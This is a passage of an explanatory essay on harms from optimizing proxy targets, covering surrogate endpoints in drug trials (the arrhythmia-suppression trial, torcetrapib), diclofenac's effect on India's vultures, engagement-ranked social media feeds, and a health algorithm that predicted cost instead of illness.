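5. How large was it? American shares lost about $1 trillion in value in four trading days of 1987, an unknown part of it because of portfolio insurance. For 2022, Pinter and colleagues put the discount at its worst at roughly 7 to 10%. If LDI funds had sold all £25 billion of gilts at that discount, they would have lost about £1.7 billion to £2.5 billion to the buyers. The harm to everyone else would have been larger if the Bank had not intervened, but nobody can observe that counterfactual. A harm-to-gain ratio would also need the value of the protection that these hedges gave in all the years without a crash.

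## Medicines that improved the measured endpoint and did harm elsewhere, since the 1980s

Randomized trials, which use chance to decide who gets a drug and who gets a placebo (a dummy treatment), are a good way to find out what an intervention does. But many trials don't measure what patients want, which is usually to live longer or feel better. Instead, they use a proxy, as the delivery firm did with scanned parcels. This proxy, called a *surrogate endpoint*, is a result that appears sooner, such as a steadier heart rhythm, lower cholesterol or a smaller tumour.

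### How a drug can improve a surrogate and still kill

A trial that counts heart attacks and strokes often needs several thousand patients and four or five years. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, argue that such requirements push researchers towards smaller and shorter trials. People with a deadly disease may also die before a slow trial ends. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs, therefore introduced "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug because of its effect on a surrogate while further trials test whether patients benefit.

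Suppose a drug changes a surrogate endpoint by *a*, each unit of that change alters the death rate by *b*, and the drug's other effects alter the death rate by *c*. Its total effect on the death rate is *ab* + *c*. A trial that tracks only the surrogate can measure *a*, but not *b* or *c*. Doctors guess *b* from the fact that patients with worse readings die sooner, and they assume *c* is zero.

The guess about *b* can be wrong because a surrogate may be a symptom of the disease rather than a cause of death. Fleming (2005), in *Surrogate Endpoints And FDA's Accelerated Approval Process*, gives the example of pregnant women with HIV. Those with fewer CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, infect their babies more often. But the risk comes from the amount of virus in the mother's blood, so a drug that raised her CD4 count just before birth would probably not protect the baby,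 though it would not necessarily do harm.

If a drug improves a sound surrogate but kills patients, it must also affect survival in a way that bypasses the surrogate. Fleming describes a trial in AIDS patients with a bacterial infection of the blood. Higher doses of the antibiotic clarithromycin left 80% fewer bacteria than the lowest dose. Within twelve weeks, 5.7% of patients on the lowest dose had died, compared with 25.5% on twice that dose and 28.0% on four times that dose.

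This can be ruled out only if the surrogate captures the drug's entire net effect on the outcome, which means *c* must be zero in the formula. The statistician Ross Prentice set out this condition. It is hard to check without knowing everything the drug does in the body.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, many people have premature heartbeats, and those who have them often are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, flecainide and encainide, suppressed these beats very well. They went on sale in the United States in 1986 and 1987, and doctors soon gave them even to patients whose premature beats caused no symptoms. According to Fleming, many doctors were so sure of the benefit that they thought it unethical to give anyone a placebo.

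The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, recruited people who had survived a heart attack, had at least six premature beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none. Everyone first tried encainide, flecainide or moricizine, and only patients whose premature beats were suppressed entered the randomized part. By March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had done so, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). This selection favored the theory that suppressing premature beats would prevent deaths, and it means that a failure to control the heartbeat can't explain the deaths that followed.

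After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
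| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Deaths from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, nearly tripled. The most likely reason is that the drugs suppressed harmless extra beats but sometimes caused fatal rhythms, although the investigators could not establish the mechanism. In the first count, the drugs added 4.7 deaths per 100 patients. If suppressing the extra beats saved anyone, the rhythms caused by the drugs must have killed more than that.

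The investigators continued with moricizine but stopped that trial early too, because of extra cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992). They did not know whether the results applied to other kinds of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of the drug's current use, argues that doctors have extended the warning to heart conditions that the trial never tested.

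### How many people did the heart drugs kill?

The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke (Maloney 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*). Fleming estimates 250,000 to 500,000 patients a year. If 200,000 users had all been like the trial's patients, the drugs would have caused about 9,400 extra deaths in ten months. But many took them for other rhythm problems, so that figure is probably too high.

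In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) tested the claim in the book *Deadly Medicine* that such drugs had killed as many Americans as a war. The national death rate from coronary disease fell steadily from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990. It did not rise above its trend when sales peaked, or fall below it when sales dropped by 75% after the trial. Anderson and colleagues conclude that this easily rules out 6,000 or more extra deaths a year.

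That is too confident, because it assumes that the rate would have fallen in a straight line without the drugs, at a time when clot-dissolving treatment was changing heart attack care. Their sales figures are a better argument. Total prescriptions for this general type of drug did not grow when the new ones arrived, so many patients would otherwise have taken an older one. If the older drugs were also dangerous, the new ones may have added few deaths even though the treatment was killing people.

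A warning had come in 1980, when the British cardiologist John Hampton and his colleagues gave a related drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with a suspected heart attack and a placebo to 47. Nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. Recordings from the sixth week, which could not include patients who had died, showed severe irregular rhythms in 2 of 24 patients on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo, according to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*.

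Hampton's team attributed the deaths to chance. In *Therapeutic fashion and publication bias* (2015), an essay for the James Lind Library, he recalls that they had expected about that many deaths overall and had not planned to compare survival. Several journals rejected the team's paper, and it appeared only in 1993. Hampton now thinks the drug probably did cause the deaths. He also believes that pooling the early trials of such drugs could have helped avoid tens of thousands of deaths, which is hard to reconcile with Anderson's figures unless the older drugs caused a large share of them.

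### Torcetrapib

People with more HDL, often called "good" cholesterol, tend to have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raised HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, gave 15,067 patients either torcetrapib with a statin (a standard cholesterol drug) or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL was up 72.1% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, was down 24.9%, but they had a 58% higher risk of death and a 25% higher risk of a major cardiovascular event than patients on the statin alone. The researchers stopped the trial early.

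Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less. This suggests that higher blood pressure did not cause the harm. Aldosterone may have caused it in some other way, or blocking CETP may itself be harmful. The trial could not show which explanation was right, and only the second would count against every drug that blocks CETP.

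### Where surrogates work

Blood pressure is nevertheless one of the best surrogates in medicine. Fleming considers it validated as a predictor of stroke because researchers have compared the two in hundreds of trials, but he limits this to well-studied types of drug, such as beta-blockers and low-dose diuretics. Trials of strict and lenient targets address the separate question of how far to lower the pressure.

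A substitute endpoint also worked in colon cancer. Fleming describes an analysis of 15 trials of fluorouracil-based chemotherapy given after surgery. In 18 comparisons, a treatment's effect on recurrence or death within three years closely matched its effect on survival at five years, so researchers could judge similar treatments two years sooner.

Fleming thinks that keeping HIV undetectable for six months is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit in advanced disease, a weaker endorsement than he gives to blood pressure. He ranks the number of infected babies higher as a surrogate when pregnant women take a short course of antiretroviral drugs, because fewer infections then reliably mean less illness and death. Feeding babies formula instead of breast milk also prevents HIV infections, but where the water is dirty it exposes them to other deadly infections, so the same surrogate can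 be misleading when used to judge formula.

Validated surrogates were rare when Fleming wrote in 2005, and he thought most markers showed only that a drug had some biological effect. Accepting a less certain surrogate can still be right when patients would otherwise die waiting, as long as a later trial measures deaths.

### Cattle painkillers and India's vultures

Even counting every death among the patients in a trial would not have revealed the harm from diclofenac, a common painkiller that is safe for people and cattle. After its patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies made cheap versions, and from 1994 many farmers gave it to their livestock.

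India had perhaps 50 million vultures, which ate most of its dead cattle. A flock can strip a cow to the bone in 40 minutes. But even traces of diclofenac in the meat cause kidney failure in several vulture species, and the birds die within weeks. Their numbers fell by more than 95% in a few years. Frank and Sudarshan (2024) note in the appendix to *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* that there were almost no repeated large surveys, because people had always thought vultures too numerous to count. Researchers identified the drug as the cause only in 2004.

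Hindus do not eat cows, and Muslims do not eat animals that died without halal slaughter, so the carcasses piled up at dumps on the edges of towns or went into rivers. Dogs and rats eat carrion too, but they leave flesh behind and spread diseases such as rabies.

Frank, the economist who studied the North American bats, and Sudarshan estimated how many people died as a result. They used maps of where the three poisoned species lived to divide Indian districts into those well and poorly suited to vultures, and compared how death rates changed in the two groups after 1994. For example, if the rate had risen by 0.6 deaths per 1,000 people in the well-suited districts and by 0.1 in the others, the estimated effect would be 0.5 deaths per 1,000.

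Before 1994 the death rates in the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards they diverged, and the gap levelled off around 2000, when few vultures were left. In 2000–2005, vulture districts had 1.26 more deaths per 1,000 people than the comparison predicts. Frank and Sudarshan prefer a lower estimate of 0.48, or 4.7% of the normal death rate, which they get by allowing each state its own trend. They convert it to 104,386 deaths a year among 430 million people. Multiplying 0.48 per 1,000 by that population gives about 206,000, and they don't explain the difference in the main text.

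Other evidence supports the proposed path. After 1994, water samples from towns in vulture districts contained less oxygen and more than twice as many faecal bacteria. National sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996. Deaths also rose more in places with many livestock, although this difference cannot be distinguished from zero under stricter controls for other changes in each state. Nobody counted stray dogs systematically until 2012, so it is unclear how much their numbers grew.

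The main estimate uses only the 153 districts, out of 340, with complete death records. In a larger sample of up to 324 districts, the effect shrinks to between 0.16 and 0.26 once the analysis includes state trends or similar controls, and it is no longer clearly different from zero. In urban areas it remains above 0.6 and clearly different from zero.

Dalvi, Ganu and colleagues dispute Frank and Sudarshan's result in *Did Vulture Decline Increase Death Rates in India?* According to a reviewer on Qeios, their first objection is that the official records undercount deaths. Frank and Sudarshan agree that the records miss about half. A constant undercount would not create a false rise in deaths, but faster improvement in registration in vulture districts could. The state controls are meant to guard against that, and they also shrink the estimate. Frank and Sudarshan reply that such controls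 remove part of the real effect too, because it also grew over time. The poisoning of the vultures is well established, and extra human deaths in towns are likely, but the national total could be far from 100,000 a year.

India banned diclofenac for animals in 2006, but surveys up to 2018 found widespread illegal use, some of it with doses meant for people. The main alternative, meloxicam, costs about the same but takes roughly four hours to work in cattle, compared with 15 minutes for diclofenac.

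### The five questions

1. What was the target? For the heart drugs, fewer premature beats. For torcetrapib, more HDL. For diclofenac, cheap and quick pain relief for cattle.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Yes, in all three cases.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? Premature beats and HDL were poor proxies for survival. The heart drugs' ability to worsen rhythms was on the label, but Maloney reports that advertisements played it down. Vultures were unmodelled until 2004, and for farmers who kept using diclofenac after the ban they were untargeted.
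4. How did the harm come to light? Randomized trials that counted deaths exposed both drugs for people, torcetrapib before it went on sale. Birdwatchers and biologists noticed the missing vultures, and the estimate of human deaths came two decades later.
5. How large was it? In the first count, encainide and flecainide caused about one extra death for every 21 patients in ten months, with no survival benefit to set against it. Frank and Sudarshan value the deaths linked to the loss of vultures at $69.4 billion a year. At the lowest estimate from their larger sample, the figure would be about $23 billion, with a margin of error that includes zero. A harm-to-gain ratio would also need the value of diclofenac to farmers, and compared with meloxicam that is now a few hours of faster relief.

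## Feeds ranked for engagement, 2009 to today

Social media companies also work with a surrogate. People want a feed, the scrolling list of posts on their screen, to show them things they are glad to have seen. Software cannot observe that, so the companies measure *engagement* instead, which means clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. More engagement also brings in more advertising money. Early feeds listed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. Facebook began sorting its default feed by popularity in 2009, Twitter (now X) introduced a ranking algorithm in 2016, and most large platforms now rank posts by default.

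### How software ranks a feed

When someone opens the app, the software collects candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. A model trained on past behavior then predicts how likely this person is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction, including reposting, replying and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The software multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w*, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their scores:

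score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

Suppose a platform weights a like at 1, a share at 5 and a reply at 10, and has two posts to rank for one reader.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 |
| An insult aimed at the reader's party | 4% | 5% | 3% | 0.69 |

The insult ranks first, although the reader is less than half as likely to like it. The formula doesn't refer to anger, but angry people reply, and a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one. If all three weights were equal, the posts would tie at 0.12, so the ranking depends on weights that someone at the company chose. Facebook, for example, changed its weights in 2018 to favor exchanges between friends.

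Ranking raises engagement. In Twitter's own randomized tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

### Angrier posts, and political posts that readers did not want

Angry posts tend to attract more reactions, but that alone doesn't show that ranking promotes them, since people may follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues therefore compared two feeds for the same person. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. The users then saw all these posts in shuffled order and answered questions about each one.

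The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much posts or people normally vary. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move something from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Posts in the ranked feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the author's political opponents (0.24) than posts in the chronological feed. Such hostility appeared in 46% of the political posts in the ranked feed, compared with 38% in the chronological feed. Readers felt angrier after the ranked posts (0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17), though they also felt slightly happier (0.12).

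The researchers also asked whether users wanted to see posts like these. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed for posts in general, by 0.06 standard deviations, but preferred the chronological feed for political posts, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted overall but a bad one for politics. People may tell a researcher that they want less anger than they really do, which is why economists have usually trusted what people do over what they say. But users also reported feeling angrier, so misreporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

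The audit may understate the effect of ranking. People tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so some of what ranking promotes also reaches the chronological feed. However, the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the comparison covers only the top ten posts at one moment.

The obvious fix is to rank posts by what people say they want. In the example, suppose there is a 60% chance that the reader would say they want to see the photo and a 20% chance that they would say so of the insult. If the platform multiplies this probability by a weight *w* and adds the result to the score, the photo scores 0.25 + 0.6*w* and the insult 0.69 + 0.2*w*, so the photo ranks first once *w* exceeds 1.1.

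Milli and colleagues simulated a stronger version of this by sorting each user's roughly twenty posts by the user's answers alone and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But almost all the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers used hostility to break ties between equally wanted posts, the feed became much less hostile without favoring the reader's own side more. A real platform could choose from far more posts and might find civil ones from political opponents, but it would have far fewer answers to learn from, since most people never fill in a survey about a post.

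Ranking promotes more than anger. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the posts that X would show the same users in its ranked and chronological feeds in 2023. The ranked feed contained 22% more posts from entertainment accounts and 27% more from political activists, but 58% fewer from news organizations. Conservative posts were 20% more common in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were 3% more common.

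### Hiding toxic posts

If hostile posts hold people's attention, removing them should reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and three colleagues tested this in the summer of 2022 with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube, as one of them explains in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. For six weeks, a browser extension hid from a randomly chosen group of these users the posts and comments that a classifier predicted at least two in ten people would find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

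An index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, people spent about 9% less time a day and clicked on fewer advertisements. Some of the lost time went to other platforms such as Reddit. Facebook's software did not adapt to these users' calmer feeds within the six weeks and kept selecting as much toxic material for them as before.

Users who spend less time on Facebook are not necessarily worse off, even though the company is. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, the researchers varied how toxic the posts were. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again, and some toxic posts led people to ask for more. Evidently, people can be curious about toxic posts and still want more money to read others like them.

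### Switching the ranking off and on

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily change what they think. Researchers usually measure *affective polarization*, or dislike between political camps, with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

In 2020, academics ran several experiments with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta had no power to censor the findings, according to Princeton University (2023). In one experiment, Guess and colleagues studied 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users from October to December, around the presidential election, and gave some of them a chronological feed. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their polarization, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not detectably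 change.

Nyhan and colleagues found a similar result in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). They showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and none of the eight measures of political attitudes changed.

Both experiments took something away from people who had used ranked feeds for years. Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of turning ranking on. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some users and on for others. The table shows the effects of switching in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their old setting.

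| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All political attitudes above, combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
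| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first five effects in the "switched on" column are clearly different from zero. Of the people who switched to the ranked feed, 25% considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The asymmetry likely arose because people follow new accounts. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and by the end their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. People who left the ranked feed kept the accounts they already followed.

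The Meta experiments are good evidence that switching to a chronological feed would not have changed political attitudes within three months, but much weaker evidence about what the ranked feed had done before 2020. Two years of ranked feeds might lead a user who follows ten activists to follow ten more. Switching her to a chronological feed removes the ranking but leaves all twenty activists. If her opinions depend mostly on whom she follows, they will stay the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that ranking never affected them.

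People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The asymmetry also does not support the claim that Meta's experiments missed a rise in polarization, because even switching the algorithm on did not measurably raise polarization on X.

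Whether a move to the right is harmful depends on one's politics, but it belongs in this record because it was a side effect that most users had not asked for. The pursuit of engagement may not be the only cause, since a platform's owner can also adjust the algorithm to suit his own views. However, an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

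### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, so it is a crude test of whether hostile posts matter. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, varied only people's exposure to those posts. *Science* published the work in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The researchers used a language model to check each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Their software counted a post as hostile if it showed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in people's normal feeds met that threshold.

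The experiment ran on X in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 volunteers. After three days without changes, a browser extension reordered their feeds for a week. One group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group and felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party afterwards. Another group saw 23% more and felt 2.5 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide (0.2 to 4.1 degrees for the warming), but chance is a less likely explanation because two separate groups moved in opposite directions. While scrolling, people with the calmer feed also felt about five points less angry and four points less sad on a 100-point scale, but this difference had disappeared by the survey after the experiment.

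These results and the null results on X may be compatible. Dropping the ranking would remove only about a sixth of the hostile political posts, according to figures from the Twitter audit. If removing 91% of hostile posts warms people's feelings by 2.1 degrees and the effect is proportional, removing a sixth would warm them by about 0.4 degrees, which is too small a change for most experiments to detect. The calculation is rough because the two studies defined hostility differently, and it covers only a short exposure. It also fits badly with the 2.5 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues got from a 23% increase, unless the posts they added had unusually strong effects or their estimate was too high.

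Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested milder changes for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. They assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings, which worked on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time. One ranking promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources with a range of political views.

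On average, the five new rankings reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The reduction in polarization was only narrowly significant by the usual statistical test, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes. Support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents, knowledge of the news and wellbeing did not measurably change. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly under the ranking that added news and the one that inserted posts challenging political stereotypes.

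The gap between the parties on the thermometer has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States over four decades, so the new rankings undid about two and a half years of that growth. But the growth began long before anyone ranked a feed, so ranking cannot have started it.

Calmer feeds did not always reduce engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no measurable drop on X. In the longer experiment, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Time on Facebook fell in both this experiment and the one that hid toxic posts, which suggests that hostility contributes more to engagement on some platforms than on others.

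### Wellbeing

Most experiments on social media and wellbeing test the whole service rather than the ranking alone. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay people to close their accounts for a while, which removes the ranking along with the advertisements, the messages from friends and the habit of looking at the phone.

The largest recent example, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025), reports on two randomized experiments before the 2020 election. Some people left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while a control group left for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. The Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35, and the Instagram effect from women under 25. Business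 Today (2026) reports an improvement of 0.111 standard deviations for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram.

Both the reliability and the size of these figures are disputed. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) pointed out that the Instagram effect is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, as the researchers themselves had reported. The larger figure for young women comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it is a good reason to run another experiment but not a finding to rely on.

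The size of the effect led an economics blogger to title a Marginal Revolution post *Is this a lot or a little?* (2025). An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th to the 52nd percentile. The researchers compare it to about 3.8% more people saying they feel happy often instead of sometimes. The effect is small for one person, but billions of people use these platforms. An average can also hide large differences. If 6% of users improved by a full standard deviation and the others not at all, the average would still be 0.06.

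Leaving Facebook can also reduce political knowledge. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024) reports both effects from another deactivation experiment. People who left Facebook or Instagram in 2020 mostly moved their time to other apps, so the 2020 experiment compares each platform with its substitutes rather than with time offline.

There is less evidence on ranking itself. Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found an effect on wellbeing. But for the group that switched X's algorithm on, the margin of error runs from a slight improvement to a worsening of about 0.10 standard deviations. The X experiment could therefore have missed harm from a ranked feed as large as the harm Facebook as a whole appears to do.

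Much of the public worry is about teenagers, whom these experiments did not study. Observational studies link social media use with anxiety and depression, but they cannot fully distinguish whether social media makes people unhappy or unhappy people turn to their phones more. The closest experimental evidence here is the result for young women on Instagram, who were adults. Neither the small average effects on adults nor the correlations establish whether feeds are safe for thirteen-year-olds.

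### What an experiment on one user's feed cannot measure

Ranking's effect on content is the best measured of its harms. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, also found that ranking changed what people saw more reliably than what they did (Northwestern University, 2026). Effects on dislike between parties are small and depend on the method. The shift in political opinions is clearer, but it was measured only on X, during one summer.

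All these experiments changed some people's feeds and left the rest of the platform as it was, so they took everyone else's posts as given, much as the formulas for portfolio insurance took share prices as given. If a platform rewards outrage for ten years, politicians, journalists and ordinary users may learn to write more of it. That would make the chronological feed angrier too, and comparing the two feeds would not reveal the change.

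The experiment that hid toxic posts offers some evidence for such feedback, because people who saw less toxicity also wrote less toxic posts. Suppose that a 10% cut in the toxicity people see leads them to write 2% less of it, and that this reduces what others see by 2%. Those people then write 0.4% less, and so on, until the total reduction in the toxicity people see approaches 12.5%. The real multiplier is unknown, and it could be smaller if people who enjoy a fight move to another platform.

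Slow effects are equally hard to test. Even six months is short next to the years people spend on these platforms, and researchers would now struggle to find adults who have never been influenced by ranked feeds. The political experiments were also run in the United States, mostly around elections, so they are weak evidence about countries with weaker institutions or less moderation.

Companies could study some of this by changing the ranking for whole regions, but outsiders cannot. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, notes that realistic experiments generally require a platform's collaboration, which platforms rarely give. Browser extensions avoid the need for permission, but they work only on computers, and people do most of their scrolling on phones.

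### The five questions

1. What was the target? A weighted sum of predicted clicks, replies, shares and other reactions.
2. Did the optimizer meet it? Yes. Ranked feeds raised engagement on X, and people used Facebook and Instagram much less when researchers switched the ranking off.
3. What did it leave out, and in which of the three ways? Engagement was a poor proxy for the political posts that people wanted to see. Hostility was untargeted wherever a company could score posts for it and gave the score no weight. A reader's later opinions and the way authors adapt were unmodelled, since the software in these examples predicts only reactions to posts.
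4. How did the harm come to light? Outside researchers compared feeds with browser extensions and surveyed the users. Meta also let academics run experiments on its platforms in 2020.
5. How large was it? On Twitter, ranking made posts angrier by 0.47 standard deviations. Its measured effects on people were mostly 0.12 or less, apart from passing emotions and impressions straight after reading a post. A harm-to-gain ratio would need the value of the extra engagement to users as well as companies, and the cost of any slow change in public life, which nobody has measured.

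## Algorithms that allocate care and benefits by a proxy, 2019 to today

Hospitals and welfare offices also use software trained on past records to rank people. The rankings help decide who gets extra nursing, a liver transplant or a visit from an investigator, so a mistake can matter far more than an unwanted post in a feed.

### Choosing what to predict

Developers train such a model on many past cases, each with the answer it should learn to predict, called the *label*. The label has to be something that somebody recorded, and it is often only a proxy for what people want to know. The model can therefore predict the label accurately and still rank people in the wrong order.

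Suppose a clinic has one place in a program of extra care and wants to give it to the sicker of two patients. Anna has four chronic illnesses and sees her specialists regularly, which costs $2,500 per illness a year. Ben has five, but he works shifts and misses appointments, so his care costs $1,800 per illness. A model that predicts next year's costs perfectly puts Anna at $10,000 and Ben at $9,000, so Anna gets the place. More data or a better model would not help Ben, because the predictions are already correct. Cost reliably shows which patients are sicker only if the clinic spends about the same on each illness for everyone.

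### Extra care for the costliest patients

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found the same problem in a widely used commercial algorithm. American health systems used it to pick patients for high-risk care management, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and race was not among its inputs.

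The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the program if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

The scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. These measurements are useful because a count of diagnoses can miss illnesses in people who seldom see a doctor.

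Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. A smaller share of the spending on them went to surgery and specialists, and a larger share went to emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, stopping when the next pair would have been equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. A fair ranking would probably produce a share below 46.5%, because the simulation moved only Black patients above the threshold, even though some white patients below it were also sicker than people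 above it.

### Changing the label

Three new models give a better guide. The researchers trained them in the same way on two-thirds of the data, but each with a different label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest in the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
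|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. It also reduced the group's share of all spending by about a quarter, which matters to a health system that runs the program partly to save money. There was therefore a reason to predict cost, and most of the industry did. Using any of the three labels also assumes that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from extra care, but none of the labels measures that benefit.

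The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That result comes from stored records. Obermeyer and colleagues planned with the manufacturer to build the change into a later version, but they did not report that any patient had received extra care because of it. Later work has used the case mainly to develop methods. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a way to spot a biased label with as few as 1,024 patient records, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines how the choice of inputs affects which patients such a model identifies.

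### The British liver score

Some of the sickest patients waiting for a liver would gain little from a transplant, so a transplant program can't choose patients by sickness alone. In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the agency that allocates organs in the United Kingdom, began offering many livers according to a *transplant benefit score*. The score is a patient's predicted survival with the available liver minus their predicted survival without a transplant. The agency expected more years of life from the same livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list, according to its page *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

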